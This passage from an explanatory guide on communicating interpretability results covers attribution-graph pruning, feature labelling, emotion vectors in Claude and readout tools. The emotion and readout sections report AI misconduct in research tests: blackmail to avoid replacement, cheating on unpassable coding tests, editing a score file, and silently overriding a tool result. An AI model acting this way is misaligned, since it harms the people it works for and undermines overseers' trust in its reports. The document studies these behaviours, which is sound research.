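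This typically leaves one in 10 features and one in 500 arrows. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. Hundreds of features can still remain, so the researchers also merge similar ones into boxes by hand. For a prompt about an acronym, they put three features for the word "digital" into one box because only the word's first letter mattered.

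A small change in the threshold can decide whether a feature appears. Suppose the chatbot's reply to the invented customer depends on features for complaints (40% of the influence), apologies (25%), prices (12%), deceit (10%), dates (8%) and greetings (5%). The first three add up to 77%, and adding deceit would bring the total to 87%. The board would therefore see deceit in the diagram with a threshold of 90% but not with one of 80%, even though the chatbot did the same thing in both cases.

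The ranking ignores signs, so a feature that strongly suppresses the reply can rank as high as one that promotes it, and the diagram needs a different style of arrow for each. A feature's absence from the diagram is weak evidence that it was irrelevant. In the acronym example, the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected which tokens the model drew on, and their method does not trace that effect.

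Pruned graphs also look tidier than the calculations behind them. After pruning, the method in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) discards everything that no longer connects to the output. This guarantees that every remaining part lies on a path to the output, so the graph's neatness is not a discovery about the model.

The influence scores are informative. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of removing the first. But several reasonable ways of choosing which scores to draw can produce quite different pictures.

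Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, took attribution graphs for short factual prompts to two small language models, pruned each graph in nine ways, and measured how much the resulting diagrams differed. Two diagrams of the same graph shared, on average, about a third of the arrows that appeared in either. If each had 100 arrows, they would have about 50 in common.

Parekh's remedy is to count how many versions each arrow appears in. Arrows in all nine versions form the core, those in at least half are possible alternatives, and the rest are probably noise. The core was about one-fortieth the size of all the versions combined, yet its arrows carried 81% of the total influence in one model and 89% in the other. Copying the core features' activations from another prompt also moved the answer much further towards that prompt's answer than copying the activations of the same number of random features.

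A team could draw core arrows, which appear in every version of the diagram, as solid lines and the others as dashed ones. To find the core, it has to vary the settings in different directions, for instance by keeping more features but fewer arrows. If it only loosens both thresholds step by step, each diagram will contain the previous one, and the core will be the same as the strictest version. Even when the settings are varied well, the core is only known to be stable across the ones the team tried.

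Changes in other settings can reverse the conclusion. Mahale (*Explanation Multiplicity*, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an old language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to". Mahale searched for the parts of the model responsible, using thousands of combinations of published settings, and turned each result into a statement suitable for the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems.

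Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a result, 47.9% attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 43.6% to late layers. A typical pair of diagrams shared only 4% of their connections. Some of the disagreement came from large differences in diagram size, but even when the diagrams were of equal size, two analyses pointed to different layers 27% of the time. The rate for random diagrams of equal size was 38%, so the searches did better than chance. This is one task in one old model, but a regulator who received a single diagram could not have known that another competent analyst could have reached the opposite conclusion.

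Some sparse autoencoders drop features before the graph is pruned. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that score every candidate feature, keep a fixed number of the highest and set the rest to zero. One of them keeps 16 of 32,768 features. Suppose an autoencoder keeps three features, and the four highest scores are 9, 7, 5.1 and 5.0. The fourth feature is set to zero and is missing from the graph. If an intervention lowers the third score by 0.2, the third feature drops from 5.1 to 0 and the fourth jumps from 0 to 5.0.

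When Li removed one feature, such swaps changed the selection in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph cannot predict this because it keeps the selection fixed. Li's alternative predicts the new scores and then selects again. On a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change, this reduced the typical error from 0.739 to 0.121 in one pair of autoencoders.

Features just below the cutoff also help explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model can yield different graphs. Li reconstructed one autoencoder's graph from another's. The reconstruction captured 85% of the original when Li used all of the second autoencoder's features, but only 47% when Li used just the features that autoencoder had selected. Adding the tenth of unselected features nearest the cutoff made up about three-quarters of the difference.

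Li tested only very small models, and the improved graph was worse at predicting the model's output on a grammar task. So a more accurate account of which features switch on is not necessarily a better account of behaviour. Still, a feature that appears in one graph but not in another may have only narrowly missed the cutoff, so readers should not assume that it was active in one case and irrelevant in the other.

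A team should at least print what the pruning removed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in image-generating models, reports that pruning cut the number of features by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of arrows by a factor of 10, and raised the error by about 4 percentage points. A board can understand a note like that without knowing how the pruning works.

### Distances in maps of features

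Readers also look for meaning in where things are on the page. Ameisen and colleagues had to point out that the positions of the boxes in one of their diagrams did not match the positions of the words in the prompt. The problem is greater in two-dimensional maps, where researchers plot thousands of features as dots and try to place similar ones close together.

A feature corresponds to a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a flat page cannot reproduce all the distances in that space. For example, 1,001 points can all be the same distance from one another in 1,000 dimensions, but at most three can on paper.

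Suppose the invented deceit feature and three others, for apologies, fiction and contract law, are all exactly 1 unit apart. The mapping program might place them at the corners of a 1-unit square, with deceit next to apologies and fiction and diagonally opposite contract law. Deceit would then appear about 1.41 units from contract law. A board member would conclude that the chatbot treats deceit as closer to fiction than to contract law, although the actual distances are equal. If the program had swapped fiction and contract law, the board member would conclude the opposite.

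Two common mapping programs, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are much less reliable. The layout can also change with the random seed and the number of neighbours used, so researchers should redraw the map several times and mention only the groups that keep appearing.

These maps are useful for browsing because a researcher can click on a dot and inspect its neighbours. In print, a list would be more useful to the board. It could name the five features nearest to the invented one and give the original distance to each, so that readers don't have to measure the gaps between dots.

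## Naming features and describing internal states in words

A list of neighbouring features helps the board only if the features have accurate names. Features do not come with names, so a person or another model has to choose them. People can then repeat a short name such as "deceit" in minutes and headlines without the evidence that appeared beside it in the figure.

### How a feature gets its label

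Researchers label most features after finding them. A researcher looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what the passages have in common. Doing this by hand for thousands of features takes too long, so teams usually give the strongest examples to a language model and ask it for a short label.

Researchers can also start with a list of words. For "gratitude", for example, they collect passages that express gratitude and compute the pattern of network activity that distinguishes them from other passages. This method yields a pattern for every word on the list, whether or not the network represents that word's meaning as a separate concept. The number of patterns therefore reflects the length of the list and is not a finding about the network.

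### Scoring a label

To score a label, researchers record how active the feature is on each of many inputs and whether each input contains the labelled concept, as judged by people or a model or as marked in an existing dataset. The score measures how well the two records agree. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that the choice of score matters a great deal. Its example is an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

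| Proposed label | Share of firings that fit the label | Share of the label's cases that make the neuron fire | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Only overlap picks out "pet" as the single best label. The most common check shows people the strongest examples and asks whether the label fits, which measures only the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so they call the first column recall and the second precision. For the invented deceit feature, the firings were the prediction, and the names were the other way round.)

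Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scores on real neurons whose correct label they knew or could estimate. They made each label too narrow by removing half of the marks indicating that the concept was present, or too broad by adding random marks until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases.

| Score | Neurons on which it fell after removing marks | Neurons on which it fell after adding marks |
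|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |
| Share of the label's cases that make the neuron fire | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, on strong examples plus a random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on a random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: overlap, correlation, cosine similarity, and two scores that combine precision and recall (F1 and AUPRC). But correlation failed when strong examples made up half of the sample, and several well-known studies of language models have scored their labels this way.

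Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. The invented deceit feature fires on 400 of 10,000 passages, including 140 of the 200 that are deceitful. The label "deceit" is right about 9,680 passages, an accuracy of 96.8%. A label for something that never occurs in the corpus, such as "volcanoes", would be right about the 9,600 passages where the feature doesn't fire and score 96%.

An overly broad label can also look better than "deceit" on a grid of examples. Suppose 380 of the 400 firings involve some kind of dispute and 140 involve deceit, so "disputes" fits 95% of the firings and "deceit" only 35%. But suppose also that 3,800 passages in the whole corpus involve disputes and only 200 involve deceit. The overlap, which is the number of firings that fit the label divided by the number of passages that fire the feature, fit the label or both, is then 380 / (400 + 3,800 − 380),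 or 0.10, for "disputes" and 140 / (400 + 200 − 140), or 0.30, for "deceit".

Passing both tests does not make a score sufficient. Oikarinen and colleagues add that researchers should score a label on data they did not use to write it. Their tests also cover only labels for what activates a feature, so a label with perfect overlap could still be wrong about what the feature does to the output.

### When to leave a feature without a label

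A model asked to label a feature will nearly always produce a label, even if the feature comes from a network with random weights. So a team should set a rule for rejecting labels before seeing the scores. It might print the label as is if the overlap on new passages is at least 0.5, add a question mark and the score if the overlap is between 0.2 and 0.5, and otherwise print only the feature's number and "no reliable label". These cutoffs are judgement calls. The label "deceit", with an overlap of 0.30, would get a question mark.

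There are reasons not to be too strict about labels. Nobody can search for a feature that has only a number, and a feature that matters for safety might go unnoticed among hundreds of others. A low score may also mean that the researchers looked for one idea when the feature combines two, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues allow labels such as "water or river". A tentative label can still be tested, but it should not appear in a board paper without its score. The team should also say how many features it left unlabelled, or readers will assume that the named ones account for the whole calculation.

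### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The choice of words matters most when a label names a mental state. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2026) described patterns for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers started with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".

For each emotion word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The instructions prohibited the word and its direct synonyms. The researchers fed the 1,200 stories back into the model, recorded the activations from the 50th token onwards and averaged them. Then they subtracted the average across all emotions. If a unit averaged 5 on the stories about desperation and 3 across all emotions, its entry in the "desperate" vector would be 2 at this stage. They also removed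 the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting list of numbers is an emotion vector, and the activity of "desperate" on a new token measures how far the token's activations point in the vector's direction.

Several results suggest that the vectors capture more than vocabulary. When researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose became dangerous. The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differ also correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

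Other plots show a vector's activity as red and blue shading on a conversation. The "surprised" vector is highly active in a passage about a contract that a user mentioned but did not attach, and the "desperate" vector in a passage about how much of its token budget the model has used. These examples come from the 50 transcripts, out of more than 6,000, that activated each vector most, so they have the usual weaknesses of top-activating examples. Each transcript also has its own colour scale, so readers cannot compare shades across transcripts.

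Plainer labels would fit some of the examples. "Panicked" was active when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that "surprised" may respond to any violated assumption, and they describe "desperate" as tracking urgency or pressure to reach a goal. A reader who saw "mismatch" and "urgency" above the same plots would probably form a different idea of the model.

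The plots also don't show whose emotion a vector represents. In one staged test, the model acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to restrict it is having an affair. The "desperate" vector first rises sharply on an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet. It is active again when the model reasons its way to blackmail. The researchers found no separate set of vectors for the assistant's emotions; the same ones also represent the emotions of users and fictional characters.

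### What the interventions did

Sofroniew and colleagues tested for causal effects by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting it. In a version of the test where another AI system was about to replace the assistant, they used vectors 5% as long as a typical activation vector.

| Change to the activations | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
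| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted, or "calm" added | 0% |

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% with it strongly added. The paper calls this a fourteen-fold increase, but both figures come from altered models. On one of the tasks, the unaltered model cheated 30% of the time, and smaller changes moved the rate to 0% or 100%. In one example with "desperate" added, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

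The vectors also influenced the model's choices between activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had been evenly split between two activities would then choose the raised one about 77% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that the vectors affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that each vector does what its name implies. Adding "happy" reduced blackmail, but so did adding "sad". A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, while a large amount led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. The researchers can explain each result in terms of human emotion, but few readers would have predicted all of them from the labels.

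The blackmail figures, including the 22% rate, come from an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They do not apply to the released model, which recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone in it. That good behaviour is not entirely reassuring, because in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the released model threatened blackmail some of the time after researchers removed the patterns associated with words like "fake" and "fictional".

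### The case for emotion words and the objections

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's post about the study, defends the use of emotion words. To predict human writing, a language model has to learn something about how angry or frightened people act. Developers then train it to play an assistant, and the post argues that what the model learned about people also shapes how the assistant behaves. "Desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with demonstrated effects, and people who refuse all such words may miss important behaviour. Anthropic also thinks human psychology is a useful baseline for noticing where a model differs from people.

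Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. They also list important differences from human emotion: the model has no body, it uses the same emotion vectors for every character, and those vectors mostly track whichever emotion helps to predict the next words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but these vectors may not stay active. The researchers add that their methods could have missed a more lasting state.

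The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think the term still claims too much. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that an emotion has at least two functions. It interprets a situation, and it reorganises how a person responds, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They accept that Claude partly does the first but see no evidence of the second, because the vectors change what the model writes in the same way as any other part of the context. They would prefer to call the vectors representations of emotion concepts.

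Another objection is that brain studies have not found a consistent signature for each emotion, so a single stable vector for fear looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. The method strengthens this objection. Averaging 1,200 stories produces one vector per word however much the stories vary, so the existence of a "fear" vector cannot show that fear works the same way each time.

Their argument about attention is less conclusive. They say the model cannot reorganise its processing because every pass through the network has the same structure. The sequence of operations is fixed, but the activations determine how much weight attention heads give each earlier token. An added vector could therefore narrow the range of earlier tokens the model uses. Researchers could test this by comparing the attention weights with and without the "afraid" vector.

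The two sides are closer on the main point than their titles suggest, since Sofroniew and colleagues also advise readers to treat the results as evidence of represented concepts. They disagree about whether "emotion" is a useful name for a concept that affects behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes a middle position, accepting a limited form of functional emotion in current models but denying that this amounts to an emotional character, which would need an agent that persists.

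Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks the narrower question of whether anything in a model works like pleasure or displeasure. He finds that the evidence from three studies, including this one, does not rule out preferences, value judgements, role-play or judgements about what others would find pleasant as explanations. In another of the three, Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations as though the models had taken part in them, and asked which had made them "more happy / less sad". The answers were fairly consistent, but the emotional words came from the question.

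### From the paper to the headline

The paper's title refers to emotion concepts, but its abstract moves from "representations of emotion concepts" to "functional emotions" within a few sentences. Anthropic's post keeps the title and the warning about feelings, but also discusses how to give models a "healthier psychology", the paper's phrase. According to Williams, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke of states rather than concepts at the presentation of a papal encyclical: "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease".

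Glassner's *Do Chatbots Have Emotions?* cites the Wired headline "Anthropic Says That Claude Contains Its Own Kind of Emotions". The headline retains a hint of the qualification but omits "concepts" and "functional". A page from Stanford's Luo Lab suggests that the experiments could lead to "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention".

Specialists also lose details when they summarise. Goldenberg and Gross write that Anthropic reported finding 171 representations, but 171 was the length of the word list. They attribute the 72% blackmail rate to adding "desperate" while suppressing "calm", but these were separate experiments. They also describe the 22% as a rate across a set of scenarios, but the paper gives it for a single scenario. None of these slips changes the overall picture, but a board paper that copied its numbers from their post would repeat the mistakes.

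"Concept" is the most important word to keep. A model can represent the concept of grief without being in a state of grief, as a good novelist can. Without the word, readers can't tell whether the researchers measured the concept or the state.

### Readouts in sentences

A text readout tool generates the interpretation itself. Anthropic published two such tools in 2026. One, the natural language autoencoder, uses one copy of a model to describe activations and a second to rebuild them. The paper has a fairly dry title, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), but Anthropic subtitled its own post "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

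The readouts are fluent largely because the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text passages. The readouts kept the style of those summaries, with short paragraphs and bold topic headings. In some early runs without this step, the readouts became garbled even as the second copy got better at rebuilding the activations from them. The readability of a readout is therefore not evidence of how well it captures the activations.

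The score for reconstruction compares the remaining error with the error from guessing the average list every time:

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt list / error of the average list).

The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the rebuilt list has 30% of the error that guessing would give. It doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

Many of the sentences are false. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training, though most were related to the subject. Claims about broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the readouts for several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for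 themes and repetition.

This advice relies on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text, unlike the more interesting claims, such as that the model suspects a test. A reader who has just seen the tool describe a conversation correctly will tend to trust its next sentence about what the model believes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use readouts to generate hypotheses, then look for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and references to Russian appeared in the readouts well before the answer began. This suggested a fault in the training data, where the researchers then found translated English questions paired with untranslated answers. In another case, the model calculated 491, received 492 from a rigged tool and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Deception appeared in the readouts, but only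 at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of their account, that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's output.

They can also edit a readout and convert it back into activations. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", and making similar edits to the rest of the readout, changed the rhyme in the carrot couplet about half the time.

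Checking for test awareness is harder. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen readouts described the model as thinking it was being tested. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model's own text showed no sign of awareness. As expected, the percentage fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards suspicion. But it depends heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one readout in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the figures are suitable only for comparisons. A figure of 20% would not mean that the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

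### Readouts in single words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, produces a ranked list of words for a given token and layer. For each word in the model's vocabulary, researchers find the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They use a Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly, averaged over many contexts. The list shows the words whose patterns are active at that token and layer.

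Anthropic's post describes an active pattern as a word that is "on its mind". A more literal description is that the activations make the word more likely to appear later. Axios went a little further with the headline "Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder" (2026), and the law firm Paul, Weiss called a podcast episode on the work "Finding a Precondition for Consciousness".

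Single words have a different weakness from prose, because the reader has to build a sentence around them. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system it was supposed to improve. "Realistic" appeared in the lens readout as the model decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks the model probably intended to make the false data look plausible, but it might instead have judged the original target unrealistic, and the word alone isn't enough to tell which. The lens also can't show ideas that take more than one token to express.

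The best corroboration comes from swapping patterns. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the readout although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which language the model named but not the language in which it continued a Spanish passage. So the model uses the information the lens captures for some tasks, but does other processing without it. These swaps worked, but swaps can also fail, as described earlier.

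In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the finding a landmark and use the phrase "mind reading", in quotation marks. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. But they warn against close parallels with the human mind, since the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. They also suspect that a readout's 25 or so active words often describe a few ideas several times over, so a long list can look like more separate evidence than it is.

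### Rules of wording

A few habits would prevent most of these problems.

- Describe the measurement before the interpretation. "The vector labelled 'desperate' was more active" is better than "Claude became desperate".
- Keep "concept" or "representation" in every version, including the press release.
- Use "believes", "wants" or "intends" only with a definition on the same page and a test that could have contradicted the claim.
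- Attribute a readout to its tool, as in "the lens listed 'fake'", and mention what else supports it. If nothing does, call it a hypothesis.
- Name the exact version of the model, and say whether the researchers altered its activations.

Plain wording such as "the vector labelled 'desperate'" becomes clumsy when repeated, and a board may not see why the vector matters. Anthropic's argument is partly right here, because a name that obscures a dangerous effect is also misleading. The team can report the effect in the next sentence: "Adding it raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% in a staged test of an unreleased version."

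Suppose the researchers with the invented deceit feature reread the 400 passages it fires on and notice that many of the honest ones contain excuses for broken agreements, such as a builder's truthful explanation for a delay. Of the 400 passages, 240 contain such an excuse, honest or not. The whole corpus has 300 passages with one. The overlap for this label is 240 / (400 + 300 − 240), or 0.52, compared with 0.30 for "deceit".

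| Name | What readers gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| "Deceit" | They see at once why the feature might matter | They hear an accusation, though most firings are on honest passages and the text may be the customer's |
| "Excuses for broken agreements" | They can check it against any passage, and it fits better | They may not see the connection with deceit, and deceit of other kinds falls outside the name |
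| "Feature 2071" | They get no false impression from the name | They have nothing to remember or check, and will take a meaning from the nearest example |

The narrower description is the best choice for the figure, with the feature's number beside it so that other researchers can find the feature. Because the team wrote the label after reading these passages, it should score the label again on new ones. If the new passages showed a similar overlap, the line plot could be captioned "Feature 2071 (excuses for broken agreements) became more active after the customer mentioned the builder's delay." The text below could add that 35% of the feature's firings were on deceitful passages, and that nobody has tested whether the feature affects the chatbot's replies.

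## Stating how uncertain the finding is

The text below the invented figure gives the board one number: 35% of Feature 2071's firings are on deceitful passages. A different 400 firings would have produced a slightly different percentage, and the board needs to know how different. A larger sample would reduce this variation, but the people who judged the passages may also have mistaken bluntness for deceit, and they would repeat that mistake if they judged 4,000 firings.

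### Four kinds of doubt

A reader who sees "92%" next to a heat map may take it to refer to the network's answer, the map, the method behind the map or the agreement between several methods. A team can quantify only some of these.

| What is in doubt | Example with the invented feature | Can a number express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The network's answer | The chatbot gives its next word a probability of 92% | Yes, if someone has checked such probabilities against outcomes |
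| The stability of the explanation | With other passages or a retrained autoencoder, the feature changes or disappears | Yes, by repeating the analysis |
| Whether the method measures what the researchers claim | The feature responds to quarrels about money, and the team calls it deceit | Mostly not, though tests can rule out particular mistakes |
| The choice of method | One tracing method puts the feature in the diagram and another leaves it out | Partly, as a count of the methods tried |

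An image classifier usually gives each category a probability, and people call the highest one its confidence. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where some participants wanted this confidence shown beside explanations, so that a clinician would know when a diagnosis was uncertain. The paper warns that the highest probability is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Developers first have to calibrate it, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Even then, it applies only to the answer, and a classifier can correctly label a photograph as a wolf with high confidence while the heat map misrepresents how it reached that label.

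Some maps add to the confusion because they explain the network's own uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates a method in which researchers run a network many times with random units switched off, make a heat map for each run, and colour each pixel by how much its score varies. The coloured pixels are those that contribute to the network's uncertainty about its answer. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes a very similar calculation by Chakraborty and colleagues, who compute the average and variation of saliency maps across a group of networks, but read the variation as a sign of which regions are reliably important. A reader could not tell the two kinds of map apart without a label.

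Repeating a measurement cannot show that the method measures the right thing. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high will do so every morning. Null comparisons and interventions can rule out some errors of this kind, and the team has to describe the rest in words.

Agreement between methods is hard to interpret. If two of three methods highlight the same region, that does not mean the region has a 67% chance of mattering, because the two methods may share a formula and its faults.

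### Resampling the inputs

The standard way to measure stability is the bootstrap, in which researchers treat their data as a stand-in for all the data they might have collected.

1. From the original 10,000 passages, draw 10,000 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some passages will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on the new set, including any search for the best feature and any cutoff.
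3. Do this at least 100 times and record which regions, features or arrows appear each time.
4. If the analysis involved training a network or an autoencoder, also repeat the training with new seeds. A seed sets the random numbers that training starts from.
5. Print how often each item recurred.

A board can follow the sentence "This arrow appeared in 83 of 100 repeats". The figure does not mean that the arrow has an 83% chance of being right, because an artefact can appear in every repeat.

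*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applied the bootstrap to circuits, the sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour and that many diagrams of a network's internals show. It studied three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion weights. When the data were resampled, the average overlap between two circuits (connections in both, divided by connections in either) was 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

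The instability starts with differences between individual prompts. Méloux and colleagues replaced each connection's value in GPT-2 small with its value from an altered prompt, one connection at a time. The effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a faster approximation that most researchers use, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the cutoff magnifies what is left, because connections near the cutoff drop in and out of the diagram.

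Changing the method made a bigger difference than changing the data. On a task about completing a year, one variant of the method produced a circuit of 10 connections in Llama and another produced one of 28. The two circuits shared only three connections, although each gave the same answer as the full model about 80% of the time.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across 100 or more resamples is above 0.8. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of 100 connections share about 89 of them. They stress that this threshold is tentative. Their measure also weights every connection equally, so a circuit could fail the test even if its main connections stayed the same. Many of the resampled circuits were also poor explanations, since their answers differed from the model's on 44% of inputs on average, and better circuits might be more stable.

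*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that part of the problem is fixable. The usual method gradually changes one prompt into another and adds up how sensitive the output is to a connection at each step, giving every step equal weight. Suppose the output is sensitive to a connection only in the first half of the steps, at 10 per unit, and the connection's activation changes by 1 only in the second half. The usual method scores the connection 5. Wu and colleagues weight each step by how much the activation changed in it, which gives 0. This is the better score because the activation did not change while the output was sensitive to it. Circuits found from different draws of data overlapped at least as much with their method as with the usual one.

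They also found variation that no method should remove. GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with nouns in many sentence patterns, and its circuits for doing this fell into two groups that shared almost no connections. A circuit averaged over all the patterns may therefore describe neither group well. Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, possibly because they averaged their circuits over whole datasets. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes guarantees of stability, notes that even replacing examples with others of equivalent meaning can change a circuit substantially.

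A team preparing a figure should first resample within each kind of prompt. If the invented feature is equally stable in complaints about builders and questions about insurance, but plays a different role in each, the board should see two diagrams, because a single diagram with many faint arrows would make a real difference look like noise.

### Repeating with new seeds

Resampling passages cannot show whether a retrained autoencoder would contain the same feature, because the autoencoder itself does not change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. In one set of autoencoders with 131,000 features each, only 30% of the features were shared.

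Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a good example of how to report this for a single feature. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds, picked one, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its 16,384 features. Two features matched if the angle between their directions was less than about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly at right angles.

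The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never, so a team should report the rate for the feature in its figure. The unstable features also tended to be less interesting. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned fragments of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, and removing them did little damage. But as a group they covered much the same region of the activations with every seed, even though each autoencoder divided that region differently, so they were not pure noise.

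This check is needed even when scores on other tests are good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on less data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, and their feature labels sometimes scored higher.

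Suppose the team with the invented feature retrains its autoencoder with 20 new seeds and finds a match in 15. "A similar feature appeared in 15 of 20 retrained autoencoders" is accurate and short. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for the long-run rate is wide, from about 53% to 89%.

If a team resamples only the inputs, its interval leaves out the variation between training runs and can be too narrow. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compared ways of explaining networks that estimate where a person is looking. At one setting, resampling the images gave a margin of about 0.10 degrees, while retraining with new seeds gave about 0.58. At another, with three trained networks, the interval from resampling images excluded zero, so one method appeared better, but the comparison across seeds did not support that. Two more training runs removed the apparent advantage, whereas more images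 would only have narrowed the misleading interval.

Saliency maps can also change with the random seed used in training, though large regions are more stable than individual pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divided images into regions and compared how much each region contributed in different networks. Most of the correlations stayed highly stable after retraining with new seeds. A hospital team would therefore be safer writing about the lower left lung than about a bright spot inside it.

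### How people read uncertainty

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested what happens when an explanation has margins of error. Online workers played quality inspectors at a winery. A program scored each wine from 0 to 100 using five chemical readings, and the workers accepted or rejected it. Bars showed how much each reading had raised or lowered the score. The alcohol and vinegar taint readings were uncertain, so their bars were too.

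The researchers analysed data from 131 participants, who each judged 15 wines with one version of the display and 15 with another. The five versions were no explanation, plain bars, bars with a margin such as ±1.0, bars that played down the uncertain readings and gave more weight to the others, and a combination of the last two. The researchers had first used violin plots, whose width shows how likely each value is, but many people in a pilot could not learn to read them.

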